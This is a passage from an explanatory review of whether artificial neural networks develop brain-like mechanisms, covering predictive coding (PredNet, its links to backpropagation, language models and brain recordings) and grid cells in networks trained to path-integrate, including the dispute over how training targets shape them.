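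The theory offered an explanation for why some neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to a short bar but respond less when the bar gets longer. In natural scenes a line usually continues, so a higher area can predict the middle of a long line from its surroundings. If these neurons signal errors in that prediction, a long bar should excite them less than a short one. Rao and Ballard's simulated network, trained on photographs of nature, showed the same effect.

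Predictive coding also has an older, looser meaning. Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, describe cells in the retina as signalling the difference between the brightness at one point and a prediction from nearby points. By that standard, the three-pixel line detector with weights 1, −2 and 1 also does predictive coding, since its weighted sum is twice the difference between the average of the outer pixels and the middle one. The same unit can therefore be described as a line detector or an error unit. Rao and Ballard were more specific, saying where the predictions come from and what the errors do.

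### The energy function and an example

Jiang and Rao express the theory as a single quantity, H, which changes in the network's activity and weights reduce. For one input and two levels, with a single number at each and without the non-linear function and the penalties on large values, it is

H = (I − Ur)²/σ² + (r − Vs)²/τ²

Here I is the input, r is the lower level's estimate and s is the higher level's. The weights U and V turn each estimate into a prediction of the level below, so Ur predicts the input and Vs predicts r. Dividing each squared error by a variance, σ² or τ², gives less influence to unreliable signals. If both variances are 1, gradient descent on H gives these rules:

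change in r = k[U(I − Ur) − (r − Vs)]

change in s = kV(r − Vs)

change in U = c(I − Ur)r

The rule for V has the same form as the rule for U. The constants k and c set the step sizes. The first rule pulls r both towards a value that explains the input and towards the value that the higher level predicted.

Suppose the input is 4, U is 2, V is 1 and k is 0.1, and both estimates start at 1:

| Step | r | s | Error in predicting the input | Error in predicting r | H |
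|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.04 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.95 |

At the start, the lower level predicts an input of 2 and is wrong by 2, so r rises by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4. Now r is higher than the top level predicted, and this second error raises s in the next step. With more steps, both estimates settle at 2 and both errors disappear.

Learning uses the same errors. With c at 0.05, applying the weight rule after step 2 would raise U by 0.05 × 0.8 × 1.6, from 2 to 2.064. Normally the activities settle first and the weights change much more slowly. In this example, settling would remove all the error and leave nothing to learn, but a real image has far more pixels than the network has estimates, so some error usually remains. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory, points out that the errors, estimates and weight changes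 in Rao and Ballard's model all follow from gradient descent on one energy function.

If r and s start at zero, there are no predictions yet, and the first step multiplies the input by a weight. Jiang and Rao note that an ordinary feed-forward layer does the same. A standard image network may therefore resemble the first moment of predictive coding without making a prediction or computing an error. To show that a network does predictive coding, researchers need to find activity that carries predictions, activity that carries errors, and corrections that depend on those errors.

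People use "predictive coding" for three separate claims about artificial networks: that engineers can build networks that use it, that it produces the same weight changes as the standard training method, and that networks develop it on their own. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others.

### Building it in: PredNet

William Lotter and colleagues published PredNet, the best-known network of this kind, in 2016. It predicts the next frame of a video. In each layer, a recurrent component carries information from earlier frames, another component uses this to predict the layer's input, and error units compute the difference between the prediction and the actual input. The errors become the next layer's input, while the recurrent components send information down to the layer below.

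PredNet has error units because its designers built them in. Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, tested whether the trained network used them as the theory requires. They trained it on 220,000 short videos of actions such as putting something on a table or only pretending to. Under the theory, error should shrink at higher levels because each level explains away part of the signal, but PredNet's average error grew with each higher layer.

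Rane and colleagues also compared two training goals. Minimising the errors in every layer, as the theory suggests, gave worse predictions than minimising only the error in the lowest layer, where the network predicts the actual frame. Lotter and colleagues had found the same with other videos. The comparison somewhat favours training on the lowest layer alone, because the scores measured only frame prediction. Still, if the higher layers did what the theory says, reducing their errors should have helped. Rane and colleagues concluded that the lowest layer makes the predictions while the rest act as one deep network that supplies context.

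The predictions were also less impressive on these videos. When nothing had moved in the last two frames, PredNet copied the previous frame, and when several outcomes were possible, it blurred the moving region. When the researchers fed PredNet its own predictions as input, it went back to copying after two steps.

Other engineers have built predictive coding into existing designs. *Predify* (2021), for example, adds feedback connections to deep networks and trains them to reduce the same kind of error as in Rao and Ballard's model. Such designs can't show whether a network would develop error units if they weren't built in.

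### Does predictive coding do the same as backpropagation?

Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how a network's loss depends on each weight. It starts with the error at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying by the weights. Many neuroscientists doubt that brains could do this, partly because the change to one weight depends on activity in all the later layers. In predictive coding, each change depends only on the error and the activity at the two ends of a connection. In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that predictive coding can still produce nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation, and the result therefore attracted much interest.

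In this version, each layer predicts the next one, and training fixes both the input and the correct output. For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, an input of 1, a first weight of 1 and a second weight of 2. The hidden activation is 1 and the output is 2, so if the correct output is 3, the output error is 1. Backpropagation multiplies this error by the second weight to get an error of 2 for the hidden unit. With a step size of 1, it raises the first weight by 2 and the second by 1.

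In strict predictive coding, the hidden activation v first moves to the value that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

F = ½(v − 1)² + ½(3 − 2v)²

The minimum is at v = 1.4. This leaves an error of 0.4 at the hidden unit and 0.2 at the output, so the weight changes are 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28. Both have the right sign, but the first is only about 1.4 times the second, whereas with backpropagation it is twice the second.

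Whittington and Bogacz found that the two methods produce more similar weight changes when the correct output moves the hidden activation only slightly from its original value. If the output error in the example has a hundredth of the influence, the weight changes, multiplied by 100 to compensate, are 1.92 and 0.98.

Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley matched backpropagation in 2020 by using the "fixed prediction assumption", which freezes all predictions at the values they had before the correct output was supplied. In the example, the output error then stays at 1 whatever the hidden activation does. The hidden error settles at 2 × 1 = 2, and the weight changes are 2 and 1, exactly as in backpropagation. This is a strange way to revise an estimate, because the hidden activation has risen to 3, which implies an output of 6, yet the output error doesn't change. *A Theoretical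 Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) describes another exact match that doesn't require frozen predictions. If the activities start at their ordinary feed-forward values, their first update gives errors equal to the backpropagation gradients.

Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, tested predictive coding outside these conditions. On handwritten digits, a five-layer network trained with strict predictive coding was about as accurate as one trained with backpropagation, although its weight changes differed from the true gradients. Training took 31 seconds, compared with 8 for backpropagation. The strict method failed to train a larger network on small colour photographs because the loss kept growing. With fixed predictions, the larger network did train, but it took 848 seconds, compared with 58 for backpropagation.

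Rosenbaum also proved that the version with fixed predictions gives exactly the right gradients if the step size is 1 and the number of steps is at least the number of layers. But in that case the program calculates each error with the same multiplication that backpropagation uses, and the additional steps only compute zeros, so it is hard to see why the brain should find either method easier than the other. Rosenbaum adds that the fixed prediction assumption does not follow from the usual derivation of predictive coding from probability theory.

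Predictive coding can train networks, and researchers are still developing it for this purpose. *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026), for example, applies it to sequences. But the link with backpropagation doesn't mean that an ordinary trained network does predictive coding when it runs. In the earlier example, the errors arise because the input and the correct output conflict. Without a correct output, the hidden activation stays at 1, the output stays at 2, and both errors are zero.

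A unit could also carry prediction errors without signalling surprise in the everyday sense. Rosenbaum calculated the errors for VGG-19, an image network, using a picture of a triceratops with the correct label. The errors were largest at the triceratops because those pixels affected the loss most, even though the label made the triceratops the most predictable part of the picture. A wrong label did produce much larger errors overall. These results are only an illustration, since they cover a few images and a network trained with backpropagation.

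### Does it emerge on its own?

Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, looked for predictive coding in networks that nobody had wired to do it. They showed recurrent networks handwritten digits that counted upwards, starting again at zero after nine. Each network had 784 units, one for each pixel. At every step, a unit received its pixel's brightness x plus feedback p from the other units, and training could change only the weights between units. The loss was the average size of the total:

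loss = average of |x + p|

The researchers used this as a stand-in for the energy that brain cells spend on firing and on passing signals to one another.

The networks learned to inhibit the digit that was about to appear, and did so more precisely as the sequence went on. Ali and colleagues identified an average of 16.7 "prediction units", whose total input differed consistently from zero at the end of a sequence, and 552 "error units", which responded differently when a digit broke the order. The prediction units were mostly near the edges of the image, where the pixels are almost always black. They did contribute to the networks' predictions, since ablating them stopped energy use from falling over the sequence, while ablating the same number of other units made little difference.

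How much of this emerged is debatable. The loss is lowest when the feedback p equals −x, so that it exactly predicts and cancels the pixel x. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimising energy and predicting the input are practically the same thing here, but reply that the loss doesn't require separate groups of prediction and error units. This defence is reasonable for the prediction units but weaker for the error units, because the design itself makes each unit's total input a prediction error once the feedback predicts the pixel. For example, a pixel of 0.8 and feedback of −0.7 add up to an input of 0.1.

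The lesion result also held for networks trained on sequences of small colour photographs, but their units divided less clearly into groups. On average, only 1.8 of each network's 3,072 units counted as prediction units and 179 as error units, and the number of error units varied widely between networks.

Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, extended the approach to units that fire in pulses, more like brain cells. Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, gave a network a series of glimpses of a scene, along with signals about the eye movements between them. The network learned to predict and inhibit what the next glimpse would show. They again trained the network to minimise the total input to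 its units, so the same objection applies.

The training goal in *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception* (Gupta and Tabas, 2026) is less open to this objection. Gupta and Tabas added noise to sequences of notes from Bach's compositions and trained recurrent networks to recover the current notes. Nothing in the loss concerned the next notes or energy. They then froze the networks and trained a linear readout to predict the next notes from the activations. As a control, a second linear model predicted them from the noise-free current notes.

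The readout from a 64-unit network beat the control only at moderate noise, with standard deviations from 0.15 to 0.4 for notes coded as 0 or 1. This makes sense because a network can pass on a nearly clean input without predicting anything, while at moderate noise, predicting the next notes helps it identify them. When the noise is very strong, the network has too little information to predict well, and even one trained for prediction did worse than the noise-free control.

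Gupta and Tabas also found signs of prediction errors. In one composition, the size of the change in a network's activations correlated at 0.85 with the size of the prediction error. But activations also change whenever the notes do. With that effect removed, the average correlation for 64-unit networks reached at most 0.29. A linear readout recovered the errors themselves better than a model given the current and previous noisy inputs did.

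This is stronger evidence than the energy studies that prediction can arise in a network that wasn't explicitly set up to predict, but it is weaker evidence for predictive coding as Rao and Ballard described it. The readouts show that the activations contain information about predictions and errors, but the network may not have separate error units or use the errors to correct its estimates.

### Language models and brain recordings

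Training a language model to predict the next token doesn't by itself show that the model does predictive coding, because the training program computes the prediction error outside the network, from the model's final scores. This error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct token. If a model gives "never" a probability of 0.25 after "Better late than", and "never" is next, the loss is 2 bits. Psychologists of language call the same number surprisal. The training program then uses backpropagation to change the weights, a step that doesn't happen when people later use the model.

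A transformer has no built-in mechanism for computing prediction errors either. A later layer can't send a prediction down to an earlier layer at the same token, and no component is designed to subtract a prediction from the actual input. A transformer could still learn to compute these errors, because attention can carry information about an earlier prediction forward to the token that actually came next. The training goal doesn't determine whether any model does this, so finding out requires examining the steps of its computation.

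Good predictions of human behaviour do not show how a language model works internally. In 2026, *surprisal is Not a Theory* compared language models whose predictions all correlated well with people's behaviour in a language task. The predictions developed across the models' layers in very different ways, and the models' internal representations differed starkly.

Much of the case for a shared predictive mechanism rests on encoding scores, which are computed much as they are for vision. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. The best model came close to the noise ceiling on two of the sets. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain better (a correlation of 0.44), while performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. The researchers took this as evidence that prediction shapes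 language processing in the brain, though some of the networks matched the brain fairly well even before training.

In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded activity from electrodes in the brains of nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They could use a word's vector to partly predict the activity recorded up to about 800 milliseconds before the person heard that word. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, analysed brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories. They found that a language model's activations fitted the scans better when they added information about words further ahead, with the largest benefit at about eight words. Their evidence therefore also points to a difference, since the brain may predict further ahead than the models do.

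Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, proposed a simpler explanation, that training on prediction produces features that are useful for many language tasks, including predicting brain scans. They took 97 sets of features from language models, translation systems and other programs, and fitted each to brain scans of five people who had listened to about five hours of stories. They then correlated the fit to the brain with three other measures:

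| How well the features predict | Correlation with fit to the brain |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.847 |
| The other sets of features | 0.864 |
| Features from an English-to-German translation system | 0.780 |

The first correlation supports Schrimpf's finding, but the second is just as high. The same reasoning applied to the third would suggest that the brain understands English by translating it into German, although none of the five people spoke German fluently.

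Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2 Small. If brain activity contains predictions of the next word, the last layer should explain something that earlier layers do not, because it predicts that word best. But the ninth of the twelve layers fitted the brain scans better than the last, and adding the last layer did not significantly improve the fit anywhere in the cortex. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) likewise reports a worse fit for larger models, although they are usually better at predicting text.

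These results don't refute predictive coding in the brain, as Antonello and Huth make clear, because brain scans are slow and coarse, and the brain might predict meanings instead of particular words. Antonello and Huth consider the version about meanings too vague to test unless its supporters say which measurements would count against it.

The recordings from before a word is heard have a similar problem, although they seem like stronger evidence. Someone who hears "ladies and" will probably hear "gentlemen" next, so brain activity in response to "ladies" could help predict the vector for "gentlemen" even if the brain predicts nothing. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses work by Ina Schönmann and colleagues, who found that such dependencies between words can explain the apparent encoding of future words.

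Even if prediction did account for these fits, researchers would still have to look inside a model to find out whether it computes prediction errors.

### The search for error signals inside transformers

Very little published work seems to have searched transformers for the kind of error units Rao and Ballard described. Some studies use similar terms for something else. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) reports "semantic prediction errors" that slightly improved a model's fit to brain recordings, raising the correlation by 0.018, to 0.303. The researchers calculated these errors themselves, by predicting each feature in one layer from the best-matching feature four layers earlier and keeping what was left over, rather than finding units in the model that carry them. Their predictions also run from earlier to later layers, the opposite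 direction to Rao and Ballard's.

The closest result comes from *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), a study of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 80 layers. G. and Lindsey measured how surprising each token was, based on the probability the model had assigned to it beforehand. They then grouped tokens by surprise and averaged the layer 21 activations in each group. The averages formed an orderly curve, so the model represents how surprising the latest token was.

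This representation also affects the model's next prediction. When G. and Lindsey inserted tokens that were more surprising than the model expected, the model became less certain about the following token, roughly in proportion to the excess surprise. They then left the text unchanged and pushed the activations towards the average for high surprise, which made the model less certain, or for low surprise, which made it more certain. Doing the same with a representation of the model's own uncertainty had only a marginal effect, even though they could read it from the activations just as easily.

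This is good causal evidence for a surprise signal, but such a signal is only part of what predictive coding requires. Surprise is a single number that measures how wrong a prediction was. The error signals in Rao and Ballard's model also show in what way it was wrong, which lets a higher level correct its estimate. G. and Lindsey say they don't know how the surprise representation comes to affect the model's certainty. Researchers would also need to find out whether the model subtracts its prediction from the actual token, and whether removing the difference stops the model from revising its expectations.

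Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report another kind of error signal. They estimated a model's chance of solving a problem after each paragraph of its reasoning by letting it finish many times from that point. If the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the reward prediction error is about +0.5. A small network they trained could predict these errors from less than 1% of the numbers in one layer's activations. They call these numbers "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells thought to signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. They call another small set, which predicts the chance of success itself, "value neurons".

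Setting the top 1% of the "value neurons" in a single layer to zero cut a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with a few unusually large values in the residual stream. Removing those values could disrupt the model even if they are unrelated to reward. Because the prediction errors concern success on a task, confirming them would support an analogy with the brain's dopamine system but would not show whether transformers do predictive coding.

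## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate, 2018 to 2026

The work on predictive coding did not settle whether a network would develop a brain-like arrangement that nobody had built in. Researchers asked the same question about grid cells, whose pattern is much easier to recognise.

### Place cells, grid cells and path integration

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells, neurons in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells, neurons in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex that each fire in many places, arranged across the floor in a lattice of equilateral triangles. The lattice is called hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours.

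Grid cells come in groups called modules, and a rat has only a few. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. Conjunctive grid cells, which are found nearby, also fire on a lattice, but only when the animal faces a certain direction.

Neuroscientists soon linked grid cells to path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. A person who walks ten steps north and ten steps east in the dark can still point roughly towards the start. Errors also add up, so the method works best over short journeys, as *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025) explains.

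*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why a grid suits tracking position during movement. In a corridor with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, a code with one place cell per position needs 12 cells. Two grid modules, one repeating every three positions and the other every four, need only seven cells in total. If the cells in each module are also numbered from 0, position 7 activates cell 1 of the three-cell module and cell 3 of the four-cell module. After a step forward, each module moves on by one cell, returning to cell 0 after its last cell, so cells 2 and 0 are active, which is the code for position 8. The same rule works everywhere in the corridor. If the cells fired at irregular places, the animal would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells.

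Experiments on animals support a link between grid cells and path integration. Lesions to the entorhinal cortex impaired path integration, and so did a genetic change in mice that disrupted grid cells but spared other cells tuned to location. These results made it reasonable to expect that a network trained to path-integrate might develop grid cells too.

To look for them, researchers let a trained network follow long simulated paths and plot each unit's average activation at every point on the floor. They compare this map with shifted copies of itself, which brings out any repeating pattern, and then rotate the result and correlate it with the unrotated version. A hexagonal lattice matches itself after a turn of 60° or 120°, but not after 30°, 90° or 150°. One common version of the grid score is therefore

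grid score = (r₆₀ + r₁₂₀)/2 − (r₃₀ + r₉₀ + r₁₅₀)/3

where r₆₀ is the correlation after a turn of 60°, and so on. If the correlations are 0.8 and 0.7 at 60° and 120°, and −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4 at the other angles, the score is 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05. A similar score based on turns of 90° picks out square lattices. Neither score proves that there is a lattice, because a map with a few blobs in a triangle can score well without repeating at all.

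### Two findings in 2018

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to track a simulated animal's position in a small arena. At each step the network received the animal's speed and direction and had to output its x and y coordinates. The loss was the squared error in these coordinates plus penalties on high activations and on large input and output weights. Nothing in the inputs or the targets repeated at regular intervals, yet some units developed activity maps with regularly spaced peaks. Others responded in parallel bands or along a wall, as some entorhinal neurons do.

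The network's grids tended to be rectangular in a square arena, with few repeats, whereas rats have triangular lattices even in square boxes. The grids were closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have usually lived in enclosures of other shapes, and suggested testing rats raised in a single square enclosure. They also noticed that units tuned to walls appeared early in training and grid-like units later. In young rats, border cells likewise appear about two weeks before grid cells mature.

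Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported hexagonal patterns in *Nature* the same year. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, and trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells instead of coordinates. The grid-like units were in an ordinary layer between the LSTM and the output, and the researchers applied 50% dropout to that layer. They wrote that such representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". They also used the network in an artificial agent that navigated towards goals.

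Both teams concluded that the brain's grid cells may be a natural solution to the problem of navigation. This conclusion depends on the claim that the grids in the networks come from training on path integration.

### How the targets select a hexagonal grid

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered an explanation of why the two teams had found different lattices. They simulated an animal in a square box 2.2 metres wide and trained three kinds of network to output place-cell activity. Two were recurrent networks that path-integrated, one of them modelled on Banino's. The third was a single layer that received place-cell activity directly and had no information about movement.

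All three gave much the same results. When each simulated place cell had a broad Gaussian response, a smooth bump centred on one spot, the networks learned square grids. The researchers then used a difference of Gaussians, which subtracts a wider bump from the first, making the target positive at the centre and negative in a ring around it. The networks then learned irregular, half-repeating patterns. When the researchers also kept the hidden units' activations from going negative, the networks learned regular hexagonal grids.

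The mathematics starts with a single hidden unit. Let g(x) be its activation at position x, and let C(x, x′) measure how similar the target outputs are at two positions. If the overall size of g is fixed, the unit is most useful for producing the targets when it maximises

Σ g(x) C(x, x′) g(x′)

summed over all pairs of positions. The unit should therefore have similar activations where the targets are similar and opposite activations where the targets are opposite.

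If the simulated place cells all have the same shape and cover the floor evenly, C depends only on how far apart two positions are. The best patterns are then built from waves, and the value of a wave is the power of the place-cell shape at that wave's spatial frequency. For a Gaussian of width 1, the power at frequency k is e^(−k²). If we subtract a Gaussian that is twice as wide but has the same total volume, the power is

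P(k) = (e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²))²

| Frequency k | Gaussian | Difference of Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Very fine waves have little power in either case because they rise and fall several times within one bump and average out. With the difference of Gaussians, very coarse waves also have little power because they are nearly constant across the whole shape, so its positive centre and negative ring cancel. Power therefore peaks in between, at k ≈ 0.96, where the wave repeats every 6.5 widths. The designer's choice of width thus sets the grid spacing, which is about 78 cm for a narrow bump 12 cm wide.

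The plain Gaussian favours frequency zero, a constant with no pattern. In a small box, however, the units can also use the next-best waves, and the coarsest that fit run parallel to the walls. Two of these at right angles combine into a square lattice, like the ones Cueva and Wei had seen.

A preferred frequency fixes the spacing of the waves but not their direction. Any mixture of directions works equally well, which accounts for the irregular patterns. Sorscher and colleagues showed that the ban on negative activations settles the direction by favouring sets of three waves whose direction arrows add up to zero. Three arrows of equal length add up to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle, and waves in those three directions combine into a hexagonal lattice.

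A unit that can't go below zero loses least with a hexagonal pattern, because that pattern dips least below zero. When each pattern is scaled so that its average squared value is 1, parallel stripes dip to −1.41 and a square lattice to −2. A hexagonal lattice dips only to −1.22 because its peaks are tall and its troughs shallow.

None of these steps involves velocity or memory. The derivation explains how a network represents targets of a certain shape, whether or not it has to path-integrate, which is why the single layer without movement signals also developed hexagons.

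Sorscher and colleagues stated in 2019 that the patterns depend "sensitively" on the place cells' shape. Three years later the same group published a longer paper in *Neuron*, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. Its first highlight was that recurrent networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". Someone who read only that highlight would think that path integration and non-negative activations were enough to produce grid cells.

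In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues, including Sorscher, used networks of this kind to predict the recorded activity of neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex. The best networks did nearly as well as predictions based on other mice, and the researchers concluded that the networks were excellent models of that area.

### Eleven thousand networks

In their 2022 paper *No Free Lunch*, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a 2.2-metre box, using code from the earlier studies. They varied the type of recurrent network, the non-linear function, the training algorithm, the random starting weights and, above all, the targets. They counted a network as a path integrator if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8.

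Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one grid-like unit. That share depends on which settings were tried, but the researchers had concentrated their search around settings already known to produce grids, which should have made grids more common. Whatever the share, the networks that learned to path-integrate without grids show that the task can be solved without them.

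The targets made most of the difference:

| What the network had to output | Grid units? |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | No |
| Polar coordinates | No |
| Place cells with a Gaussian shape | No |
| Difference of Gaussians with equal heights | No |
| Difference of Gaussians with tuned heights | Rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes with a well-chosen width | Yes |
| Difference of softmaxes with varied widths and several bumps per cell | No |

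The entry for coordinates seems to contradict Cueva and Wei, but their grids were mostly rectangular, and their training method and penalties were different.

The earlier papers described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but their code used a difference of softmaxes. A softmax rescales activities to add up to 1, so subtracting one softmax from another gives activities that add up to exactly zero, with the positive centre and negative ring in balance, as in the calculation above. Two Gaussians of equal height cancel at the centre, and their difference is negative everywhere else. The wider one has four times the volume of the narrow one, which makes the power at frequency zero (1 − 4)² = 9, compared with about 0.004 at frequency 1, so no grid should form, and none did.

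Even within the range of heights where the theory allows grids, most networks did not develop them. Schaeffer and colleagues searched this range closely with 1,086 runs, and only one matched or beat the softmax networks. Two more runs with the same settings as that one but different random starting weights did poorly. The analysis of the targets therefore gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for grids, possibly because it treats the hidden units' activity as a fixed function of position, whereas a recurrent network has to learn that relation during training.

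The grids that did appear also lacked some features of biological ones. Almost every network had only one module, and its spacing followed the width researchers had chosen for the targets. Real place cells have fields of different sizes, and often more than one field each. When researchers gave the simulated place cells these properties, the networks still tracked position equally well, but the grids disappeared.

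Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the grids appeared because the designers had built their knowledge of grid cells into the training target. They thought it very unlikely that such models would have led anyone to predict grid cells if neuroscientists had not already found them.

That left Nayebi's close match with mouse recordings to explain. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that some networks simply give the linear map more varied patterns to work with. They measured this variety with the participation ratio,

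(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the activations along one independent direction. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4. Networks with higher ratios also had higher encoding scores. This is only a correlation, and the researchers called it preliminary, but other groups reported similar relationships for vision in monkeys and hearing in people. It is another reason not to treat a high encoding score as evidence that a network works like the brain area it predicts.

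### The reply and the remaining disagreement

Sorscher and his colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They objected to the suggestion that their earlier work had relied on undisclosed fine-tuning, and argued that their theory already explained the results. They reported that grids persisted under small changes in target width, from 11 to 13 cm. They also released code in which Gaussian targets did produce lattices, although square ones.

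A year later, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered point by point in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They tested widths from 8 to 20 cm and found the grids highly sensitive to the choice, even in networks of 4,096 units, the size used in the reply. They also found that the new code for Gaussian targets used a more complicated network, similar to Banino's. That network's lattices disappeared when the critics removed dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the training algorithm, though it still path-integrated well. Banning negative activations raised the scores for both square and hexagonal lattices, but it raised the square scores more, whereas in theory it should favour hexagons.

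The critics objected that the papers presented path integration as the cause even though the decisive tuning choices had nothing to do with it and did not resemble the brain. They said they had no general objection to tuning a network.

Both sides accept that many networks path-integrate without forming grids, and that the shape of the targets and the limits on activations largely determine which pattern appears. The summary of the *Neuron* paper mentions both a centre-surround shape and non-negative firing. The two sides disagree about how narrow a range of settings produces grids, how well the theory predicts what training will produce, and how much any of this reveals about the brain.

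Whether tuning is a serious problem depends on the claim being made. Dorrell and Whittington point out that the brain could use the settings that work. They are more troubled by the training targets, because real place cells fit a plain Gaussian better than a difference of Gaussians. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks.

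Some of the early patterns may not have been grids. Sorscher and colleagues argued that the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network were no more grid-like than filtered noise. Blurring a map of random values leaves scattered blobs of similar size, and some of these maps will have high grid scores by chance. In the critics' tests, most networks trained on a difference of Gaussians also scored no better than filtered noise. A high grid score is therefore weak evidence of a grid without a comparison to filtered noise.

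### Grids without path integration, and path integration without grids

Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, made a much broader claim than either side. They trained an image network with no memory to predict the activity of 256 simulated place cells from a single view of a virtual room. It developed grid-like units even though the task did not require adding up movements. In a network like Banino's, they obtained hexagonal patterns only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each training step. Looser settings gave four-sided patterns. No clear grid appeared when the simulated place cells covered only part of the room.

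Li and colleagues then turned to handwritten digits and small colour photographs, which have nothing to do with navigation. They first used a program called t-SNE to arrange the images on a flat map, with similar images close together. The network had to output each image's position on this map, again as place-cell activity. This made the task spatial, but the network still didn't produce the pattern in the paper's title. Its units responded in scattered spots, which Li and colleagues acknowledge did not form typical hexagonal grids. The experiment with views of a room is more informative, because it supports the conclusion that grid-like patterns can come from place-cell targets without path integration.

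A path-integrating network may also contain grid units that don't do the path integration. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) tested this by ablation in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*. They used Sorscher's design, including its difference-of-Gaussians type of target, to train a network of 4,096 units in three environments. The environments had the same shape but different random arrangements of simulated place cells.

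A method that groups units with similar activity picked out 604 units whose joint activity formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. This is the natural shape for a position that wraps round in two directions, as the corridor code did in one. The activity of grid modules in real brains also forms a torus, but the network's toroidal units mostly responded in parallel bands. Only 56 of them were among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance.

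Removing the units with the highest grid scores harmed path integration about as much as removing the same number at random. Removing toroidal units did much more harm, and with 200 of them gone, the torus broke down and the network could barely track its position. The toroidal units also kept their orientation from one environment to another and largely shifted together, as real grid cells do, so in these respects they resembled grid cells more than the network's grid units did.

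The band-like units mattered much more than the grid units. The network may have had many spare grid units, but that can't easily explain the difference. Nayebi and colleagues had also found grid units relatively unimportant for path integration. According to Dorrell and Whittington, Tianhao Chu and colleagues offered an explanation in 2025, in which the trained networks split the two-dimensional task into two one-dimensional ones, with a ring of band-like units tracking movement along each direction. The grid units then combine these signals because the targets favour a hexagonal pattern.

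*Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) describes another model, a network that path-integrates without developing grid cells. The result means only that other spatially tuned units can support path integration, and that something besides the task must explain why grids form. The paper does not conclude that the brain's grid cells play no part in path integration.

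### Deriving grids from fewer assumptions

After 2022 several groups tried to specify what that something is without using targets that already favour a grid. One candidate was efficiency, the idea that a hexagonal grid is the best way to represent position with a limited number of neurons. Dorrell and Whittington disagree, arguing that when there are enough neurons, place cells are the best code under all the conditions they consider. Grid cells are weak as a pure position code because all the cells in a module repeat at the same intervals, so none of them can distinguish two places that are a full repeat apart.

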